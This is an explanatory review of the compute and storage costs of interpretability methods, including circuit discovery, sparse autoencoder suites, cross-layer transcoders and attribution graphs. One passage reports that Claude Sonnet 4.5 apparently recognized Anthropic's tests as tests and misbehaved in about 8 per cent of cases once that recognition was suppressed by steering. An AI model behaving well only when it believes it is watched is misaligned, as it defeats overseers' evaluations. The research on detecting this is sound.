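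Wu and colleagues found that when they drew new prompts from the same dataset, CEAP's circuits changed about as little as EAP-IG's, or less. Changing the wording was a bigger problem. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. They also averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

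If a model uses different circuits for different templates, averaging over all the templates can produce a circuit that describes none of them well. Researchers can search for a circuit for each template separately, but they can't list every way of phrasing a task. Wu and colleagues also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap doesn't show that the models had learned one general procedure.

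The differences can affect attempts to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to make the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

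## Sparse autoencoder suites: forward passes only, and the activations to store

Circuits made of neurons are often hard to interpret even when the scores behind them are accurate, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarizes the common hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer, to try to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions (features) from a large learned set (the dictionary). Researchers can then use features instead of neurons as the components in attribution patching.

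Training a sparse autoencoder normally requires no backward pass through the language model. Most of the resources go to collecting and storing billions of activation vectors and to training the autoencoder.

### Training on a frozen model

Let x be the activation vector of one token at one layer, with n entries. The autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The vector f has one entry for each of M features, where M is many times larger than n. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The TopK version keeps the k largest entries. JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind uses, keeps every entry above a threshold that it learns separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The loss for JumpReLU is

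L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the true derivative of that number with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Training uses an approximate derivative instead.

Backpropagation runs only through the autoencoder. The gradient for the decoder matrix, for example, is −2(x − x̂)fᵀ, which doesn't contain the language model's weights. The activation vector x is fixed data, so the model can run forward with gradient tracking off, stop after the chosen layer and keep only that layer's activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with Pythia-70M. An A100 produced 210,000 activation vectors in about 40 seconds, and all later training used the saved vectors on less powerful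 chips.

Training one dictionary can take much less compute than running the model, but training one for every layer can take more. The example model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, the encoder and decoder together have 2.1 billion weights. At 6 FLOPs per weight, training it takes about 13 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 140 billion for the model's forward pass. A single forward pass supplies activations for all 80 layers. Training a dictionary on each layer takes about a trillion FLOPs per token, over seven times as much as the forward pass, and the 80 dictionaries have 172 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model.

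The same pattern holds for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports about 11 A100-hours for generating the images and extracting activations, and about 672 for training the autoencoders. The second figure covers every configuration in the paper, so the gap for a single autoencoder would be much smaller.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

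At 16 bits per value, one token's activation vector in the example model takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes. Saving the vectors from all 80 layers takes 1.31 MB per token, or 1.31 petabytes (PB) for one billion tokens. The text would fill about 4 GB at four bytes per token, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space.

The alternative is to recompute the activations during training and discard them after use. Running a billion tokens through the example model takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 125 hours on one A100 at peak speed. A researcher who later tries a different value of λ has to run all the tokens again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would recompute if disk space were scarce or the disks were slow. They would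 also recompute if they knew every setting in advance, because the same forward pass could then feed all the autoencoders.

Slow disks matter because an autoencoder is shallow and trains quickly. For Gemma 2 9B, one training step of an autoencoder with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPUv3 chips. Each step used 4,096 vectors of 3,584 32-bit numbers, or 59 MB, so the disks had to supply about 1.3 GB per second to a single autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues therefore built shared servers that read the data for one layer and passed it to several training jobs.

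Another option is to store fewer activations and use each one several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations. As that number grew, explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, rose steeply and then levelled off. In these experiments, reusing activations reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64, which would bring the example's 1.31 PB down to between 20 and 164 TB. With fewer distinct activations, the autoencoder may miss rare features, because it can learn only features that occur in its training data. Missing a rare feature would hardly lower the explained variance.

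### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Before 2024, researchers who trained autoencoders on modern language models usually covered a single layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight model family. Each layer has autoencoders for the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream. For the 27-billion-parameter version, Gemma Scope covered only the residual stream, at 3 of the 46 layers.

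The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. It has more than 2,000 autoencoders if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to one million features, and each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes. They used 32-bit numbers, so 16-bit storage would have halved these figures.

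The project used over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, or more than 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Running 8 billion tokens once through each of the three Gemma models takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total, a hundredth of that, so training the dictionaries must have taken nearly all the compute. At 45 milliseconds per step, one dictionary of 131,072 features takes about a day to train on eight chips.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and this time includes autoencoders for every layer of the largest model too. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at all three sites of each layer. Four layers in each model have more dictionary sizes, with up to one million features for the residual stream. The suite also includes transcoders, which imitate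 MLP blocks. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 PB of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters.

McDougall and colleagues saved some compute on the autoencoders for Gemma's chat models by fine-tuning the base models' autoencoders on the chat models' responses instead of training from scratch. They also trained crosscoders, which learn features that spread across several layers. A crosscoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team limited each one to four.

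The team did use backward passes through Gemma to fine-tune a few of the autoencoders, but kept this fine-tuning short. Even a small reconstruction error may remove something the model needs, so they replaced x with x̂, ran the rest of the model and measured how much its predictions changed. The fine-tuning loss combined this change with the reconstruction error. Its gradient must pass back through all the later layers to reach the autoencoder. Separately stored vectors aren't enough for this fine-tuning, because the later attention blocks need the whole prompt.

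Many users won't need every layer. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream autoencoders from the selected layers for finding or steering features connected with a behaviour. Covering every layer is mainly useful for tracing a computation from layer to layer.

The Qwen team at Alibaba has since released its own suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers only the residual stream, but at every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries for the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B have over 50 billion weights, about twice as many as the model, and the team trained two sets with different sparsity.

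### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

Researchers have covered much less on larger models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model, but uses activations from only layer 40, over five million tokens. At 16 bits, those activations take up only 82 GB.

In April 2025, Goodfire released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Both are for layer 37 of 61, according to the name of the download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Few outside researchers could run R1 to see when a feature was active, so Goodfire also published databases of the text that activated each feature most strongly.

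Even one layer was enough for some experiments on steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to strengthen the concept it represents. Steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and it worked only after the model had written its usual opening phrase, perhaps because R1 treats that phrase as part of the prompt. Strengthening some features too much made the model return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not yet checked how common these effects were.

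In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described a similar project on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer, which filled about 33 TB after compression. Saving activations from all 61 layers would have taken about 2 PB.

Because the job needed only forward passes, Goodfire could adapt SGLang, an inference server, which is software that runs a model for many users at high speed and doesn't normally compute gradients. The engineers fed it finished text because the model can process many tokens of such text at once, which is much faster than generating new text one token at a time. The model ran on eight GPUs, each holding part of every layer. The program copied the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it never had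 to assemble a vector from eight pieces. A separate process then moved the copies to disk while the model processed the next batch. The server also mixes text from different documents and splits long documents into chunks, so the program had to record which token each vector came from.

One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished in six hours. A simpler program would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder and used its features to steer the model's reasoning during generation. This shows that some features affect the output, but not how much of the layer's activity the autoencoder captures.

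| Source | Model | Total parameters | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | All 42 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 3 of 46 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | All 62 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | All 40 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 1 of 80 |
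| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 of 61 |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 1 of 61 |

A researcher with a dictionary for one layer can see which features are active there and change them, but can't express the steps before or after that layer in terms of features.

### Whether the dictionaries are worth the expense

Linear probes and steering vectors are older methods that also need only forward passes, and they take far less compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To make a steering vector, a researcher typically subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, then adds the result to the residual stream as the model runs. At the width of Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,585 parameters, while a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 940 million.

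In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had built Gemma Scope, reported a direct comparison on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that weren't in the training set. They had expected features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

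The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. One with about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ also did worse than one trained on the original activations x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

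The features did help the team find accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. Removing these differences may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the ordinary probe might otherwise have relied on them. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched that kind of debugging with simpler methods. It also found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets but brought no consistent improvement when added to a set of standard methods. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results that disappeared against a strong enough baseline. The team's study and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* are not fully independent, because they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, but both researchers had helped to build Gemma Scope and had reason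 to hope for a better result.

Google DeepMind's team then deprioritized basic research on autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team found autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team advises building a dataset for it and trying prompts, probes and steering vectors first. These simple methods also tend to need less compute, which makes them more practical outside AI companies.

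The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had not misbehaved in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the steering vector.

Gemma Scope 2 appeared nine months after the negative results, but can be reconciled with them. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in using existing kinds of autoencoder to study circuits and debug strange behaviour than in inventing new ones.

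In its work on R1, Goodfire acknowledged that autoencoders have known limitations but called them a central tool for studying how models work. The company also uses methods that need less compute. On the podcast Latent Space, its staff described probes that add almost no delay to a running model. Goodfire retired its public autoencoder demo and API in February 2026, the month it published the Kimi K2 project, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

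The Qwen team makes a stronger case for dictionaries as tools for developing models. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the features by activation, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese. In reinforcement learning, the team strengthened repetition features to produce examples of endless repetition, which is otherwise rare, and trained the model to avoid it. Both problems were obvious from the output, so a steering vector made from good and bad examples might have worked too. A dictionary has a clearer advantage when the researcher has no examples to compare. The Qwen team also judges whether a benchmark's questions are redundant by the features they activate, which avoids testing a whole panel of models on the benchmark.

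Publishing a suite also spreads the compute used to train it over many users. Someone who downloads a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features needs about 0.9 billion FLOPs per token to compute which features are active, around 5 per cent of the forward pass through Gemma 2 9B. Sharing helps less with very large models, because few people can run the forward pass and someone must first supply the compute to train the dictionary.

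Smith and colleagues suggested looking for ways to train autoencoders with much less compute, even if quality suffered somewhat. Replaying stored activations is a partial solution because it reduces storage and the number of forward passes but not the number of training steps, which take most of the compute in a suite that covers every layer.

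## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in small open models

Even with a sparse autoencoder for every layer, it is difficult to trace how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because each layer's MLP block passes the features through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explored transcoders as a way to avoid this problem. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, rather than reconstructing its own input as a sparse autoencoder does, so its features can replace the block.

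In March 2025 Anthropic applied this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, and to a small research model with 18 layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt and the most likely next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Training the transcoders takes a great deal of compute but is done only once per model. Each new prompt needs its own graph, which takes thousands of backward passes.

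### How the method builds a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder predicts only its own layer's output. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the cross-layer transcoder computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)  and  ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

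The vector a_ℓ contains the feature activations in layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. D_{1→ℓ} is the decoder matrix through which features in layer 1 write to layer ℓ, and so on. The training loss is the squared error between ŷ_ℓ and the real output y_ℓ, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features, as in a sparse autoencoder.

Substituting these predictions for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, with this many mismatches, the replacement is a poor guide to any particular answer from the original.

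For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the transcoder's error, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, back at every layer and token as a constant, so the local model's output exactly matches the original model's. They also freeze every attention weight and normalization scaling factor at its value on that prompt. Between one feature and the next, the model then only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so each feature's input before the JumpReLU threshold is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes.

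Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a later feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them has a weight of 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a feature for capital cities contributes 1.5 and an error contributes 0.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 4, half of it from the Texas feature.

Unlike attribution patching scores, these edges are exact for the local replacement model, because its features interact linearly. They are not exact for the original model, where removing the Texas feature could also change attention weights and scaling factors.

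To find all the edges into one feature, the program runs a backward pass from that feature's input, holding the MLP outputs, attention weights and scaling factors constant. The pass gives a gradient at every earlier layer and token. For a source feature s in layer k and a target feature t in layer m, the weight is

A(s→t) = a_s (d_k · g_k + d_{k+1} · g_{k+1} + … + d_{m−1} · g_{m−1}),

where a_s is the activation of s, d_k is the vector that s writes to layer k per unit of activation, and g_k is the gradient at that layer and at the token where s is active. The same gradients serve for every possible source, so the program needs one backward pass per target feature, however many edges lead into it.

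### Training the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two open-weight models. The table adds the models' dimensions.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.56 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 1.6 |
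| Training FLOPs | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 18 |
| H100-hours at 50 per cent efficiency | 210 | 3,844 | 18 |

The model is nominally 4.5 times as large, but the training takes 18 times as much compute. A count of the transcoder's parameters explains the difference. A feature in the first of L layers has L decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. Each feature also has one encoder vector. The total is

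features × width × (1 + (L + 1)/2),

or 67 billion parameters for Gemma 2 2B and 403 billion for Gemma 2 9B. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, these numbers reproduce Anthropic's estimates to within 6 per cent. The extra features and tokens multiply the compute by 7.5, while the model's greater width and depth multiply it by only 2.4. A researcher could save compute by keeping 2 million features for the larger model, but the transcoder would probably then miss more of what the model does.

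A per-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector per feature, so the cross-layer design multiplies the decoder's parameters by about half the number of layers. But it needs fewer features to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some measures and about as well on others. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later replicated the method on small open models. In their joint report, cross-layer transcoders were generally better even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically so.

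Memory is a problem even for the smaller Gemma. At 16 bits, 67 billion parameters take up 134 GB. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each parameter. Lindsey and colleagues found that these averages generally had to stay at 32 bits for stable training. At that precision they add about 535 GB, so the total exceeds the 640 GB of a common research server before counting gradients and activations. Dropping one average halves the extra memory, and 8-bit averages worked in some cases.

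When a transcoder is split across many chips, the network between them can become the bottleneck. In Anthropic's set-up, each chip holds some of the features and computes their part of the prediction, and the chips then add their parts together. For Gemma 2 2B, each part is a vector of 2,304 numbers per token with a per-layer transcoder, and about 60,000 numbers with a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all 26 layers. Each chip performs the same number of FLOPs in both cases, because parameters fill the same share of its memory, but it exchanges 26 times as much data with the cross-layer transcoder.

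Engineers can reduce this traffic by splitting the decoder by the entries it predicts instead of by feature. The chips then need to exchange only the few active features. In a test on four A40 GPUs, EleutherAI's version of this scheme reached 47.8 per cent of the theoretical speed, compared with 40 per cent when the same code split the decoder by feature.

Much of the arithmetic is also avoidable, because a dense matrix multiplication processes even the inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that skipping these could reduce the FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not implemented this. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source training library that skips inactive features in the decoder once few enough features are active.

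Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Based on the parameter count, one pass over the data should take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 20 H100-hours at the efficiency Anthropic assumed. A small group will therefore probably need several times as many hours as Anthropic's estimates suggest.

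Transcoders also need more stored data than autoencoders trained at a single site, because training uses both the input and the output of every MLP block. Lindsey and colleagues report more than 130 TB per billion tokens for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Draye and colleagues report about 20 TB for their 300 million tokens, roughly half of what that rate implies. They reduced this to about 4 TB by storing activations at 8 bits and compressing the files, though the rounding introduced a 12.5 per cent error.

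One reason to store so many activations is to shuffle the tokens, so that each training batch mixes many documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained without shuffling were significantly worse. In the replication, skipping the shuffle made training less stable but had minimal impact on final quality, at least with large batches. If that result holds for larger models, groups with little disk space can compute activations as they need them.

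Haiku's transcoder was much larger than any of these, with 30 million features, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs. If Haiku were the size of Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation would give about 123,000 H100-hours. Despite its size, the transcoder left 21.7 per cent of the MLP outputs unexplained, as measured by normalized error, compared with 11.5 per cent for the best transcoder on the 18-layer model.

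### One backward pass for every active feature

A full graph requires one backward pass for each active feature. Haiku's largest transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt requires about 23,500 passes. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of passes and makes each pass longer, so the total arithmetic grows at least with the square of the length.

The table of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features. For 23,500 features, it has about 550 million entries, which take up 1.1 GB at 16 bits each. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would take up 110 GB.

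Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid this by building the graph adaptively. The program first runs backward passes from the likely next tokens and estimates which features influence them most. It then runs backward passes from those features, updates its estimates, and repeats this until it has processed a set number of features. This completes the most important part of the graph without computing the edges into the remaining features.

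Other researchers also limit the size of their graphs. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used graphs to judge whether code written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was correct. It kept at most 8,192 features and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text. With a limit of 7,500 features, building a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, or about 0.16 seconds per feature. Lindsey and colleagues list tracing prompts of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

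A finished graph may still have millions of edges, far too many for a person to read, so the next step is to prune it. The program takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the "Austin" feature supplies half of the output's input, and the Texas feature supplies half of the input to the "Austin" feature, the path from Texas to the output has a strength of 0.25. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the program can add up every path at once:

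B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning then keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Pruning a full graph makes it faster to read but doesn't save compute, because the backward passes have already run.

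The threshold affects how much the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70. Raising it to 95 per cent increased these to 236 nodes and 0.87.

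### From Dallas to Austin in two models

Anthropic's researchers traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and experiments on those features suggested that they determined which state's capital the model named. The model therefore did not appear to rely on a memorized direct link between the two cities.

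In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in Gemma 2 2B, using an open-source library of the same name that they wrote in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their cross-layer transcoder had 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as the largest one used for Haiku. They built the graph, read the text that activated each feature, and again found features for Texas. For a matching prompt about Oakland, they found features for California.

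To test the interpretation, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times the values they had on the Oakland prompt, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely next word changed from "Austin", at 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", at 30 per cent, and "Austin" fell to 9 per cent.

The result is good evidence that these features can control the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it, because the changes were far larger than any natural variation and the researchers chose layers where they expected an effect. Anthropic's experiments have a similar weakness, since Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

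The library makes this kind of work possible on one modest GPU. By the parameter count above, the decoders for 2.5 million features on Gemma 2 2B take up about 155 GB at 16 bits. The library keeps them on disk and loads only the decoders of active features, because inactive features contribute nothing. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B, which Google's free Colab service provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. People without a GPU can use the website Neuronpedia, where users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the replication.

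Researchers can trace only models for which somebody has trained transcoders. When Hanna and colleagues published the library, it supported models of up to 14 billion parameters, but it had cross-layer transcoders only for models of up to 2 billion and per-layer transcoders for the larger ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and had to use different kinds of transcoder for different sizes, so it also had to check that differences between the circuits didn't simply reflect the quality of the transcoders.

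Per-layer transcoders tend to give less complete graphs with longer paths than cross-layer transcoders do. For one prompt in Anthropic's tests, the prompt's tokens accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with per-layer ones, and errors accounted for the rest. For another prompt, about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

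A shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next, while the cross-layer graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real model may build up the signal over several layers, in which case the cross-layer graph omits those steps.

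### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention removes an important part of the computation. An attribution graph can trace information from one token to another, but it can't explain why a head attended to the source token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Models typically do this with heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The graph omits this search and only connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one.

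The gap is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option, but the model compared the three dates in its attention scores, so the graph doesn't show how it picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

An attention score depends on two tokens at once, so a full account would have to attribute it to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic later extended the graphs to attention, but at the time of the replication nobody had reproduced that work on open models.

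Error nodes leave another gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace a path back past them. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, probably because the transcoder's training data contained little text like it. Researchers therefore couldn't use the graph to trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. This is a serious drawback for safety research, which often deals with unusual prompts.

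The graphs also contain only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but by default those features don't appear in the graph. Comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name can reveal them.

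A transcoder can predict an MLP block's output without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over later layers. The graph's influence scores were better at predicting which features would respond when the researchers switched another one off, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

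### Tracing neurons instead of features

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expected even this to give interesting results, but both kinds of transcoder did much better in their tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparison was incomplete because Anthropic had set weakly active neurons to zero, and that a fairer test would use gradients to choose the neurons that matter.

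Arora and colleagues also treated the MLP block's hidden vector as its neurons, whereas some earlier work used the block's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They computed the scores with relevance patching, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

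They then traced the question about Dallas in the chat version of the same model. The program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

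Picking 23 neurons by hand can lead researchers to see the explanation they hope for, though the steering experiments partly guard against this. The method also depended on descriptions that other researchers had already generated for Llama's neurons. Someone tracing a new model would first have to generate descriptions of its neurons, by running a large amount of text through the model and having a language model summarize what activates each neuron. Relevance patching holds the attention weights constant, so neuron graphs, like Anthropic's graphs, don't explain how the model computes those weights. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, they have no error nodes.

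In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a faster version of the program that processes many gradients together and can split a model over several GPUs. Because the program needs no transcoders to be trained or loaded, they could use it on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the only dense Qwen3 model that had no transcoders when circuit-tracer was released. On Llama 3.1 8B, the program traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four H100s, or roughly nine seconds of one GPU's time per problem. These prompts were short, and longer ones would take more time.

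In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer an explanation for why neurons work so well. They examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and looked for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the later layers, these features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. On the Gemma 3 models, their share rose from 58 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 83 per cent at 27 billion. Much of transcoder training therefore seems to relearn neurons the model already has.

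The remaining features were less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of a million features each on the same layer, changing only the random starting values, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In a preliminary test on two small models, the features that relied most on cross-layer connections were the least like any neuron, so these connections, the compute-intensive part of Anthropic's design, may not match how the original model works. Piotrowski raised these doubts despite having worked on transcoders as a co-author of circuit-tracer.

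Transcoders kept some advantages. When the researchers looked for features that respond to a specific two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Graphs made with Gemma Scope's transcoders also traced more of the influence on the output back to the prompt than neuron graphs of the same size, although graphs made with TopK transcoders did not. Researchers who need fine distinctions between concepts or study early layers still have reason to train a transcoder.

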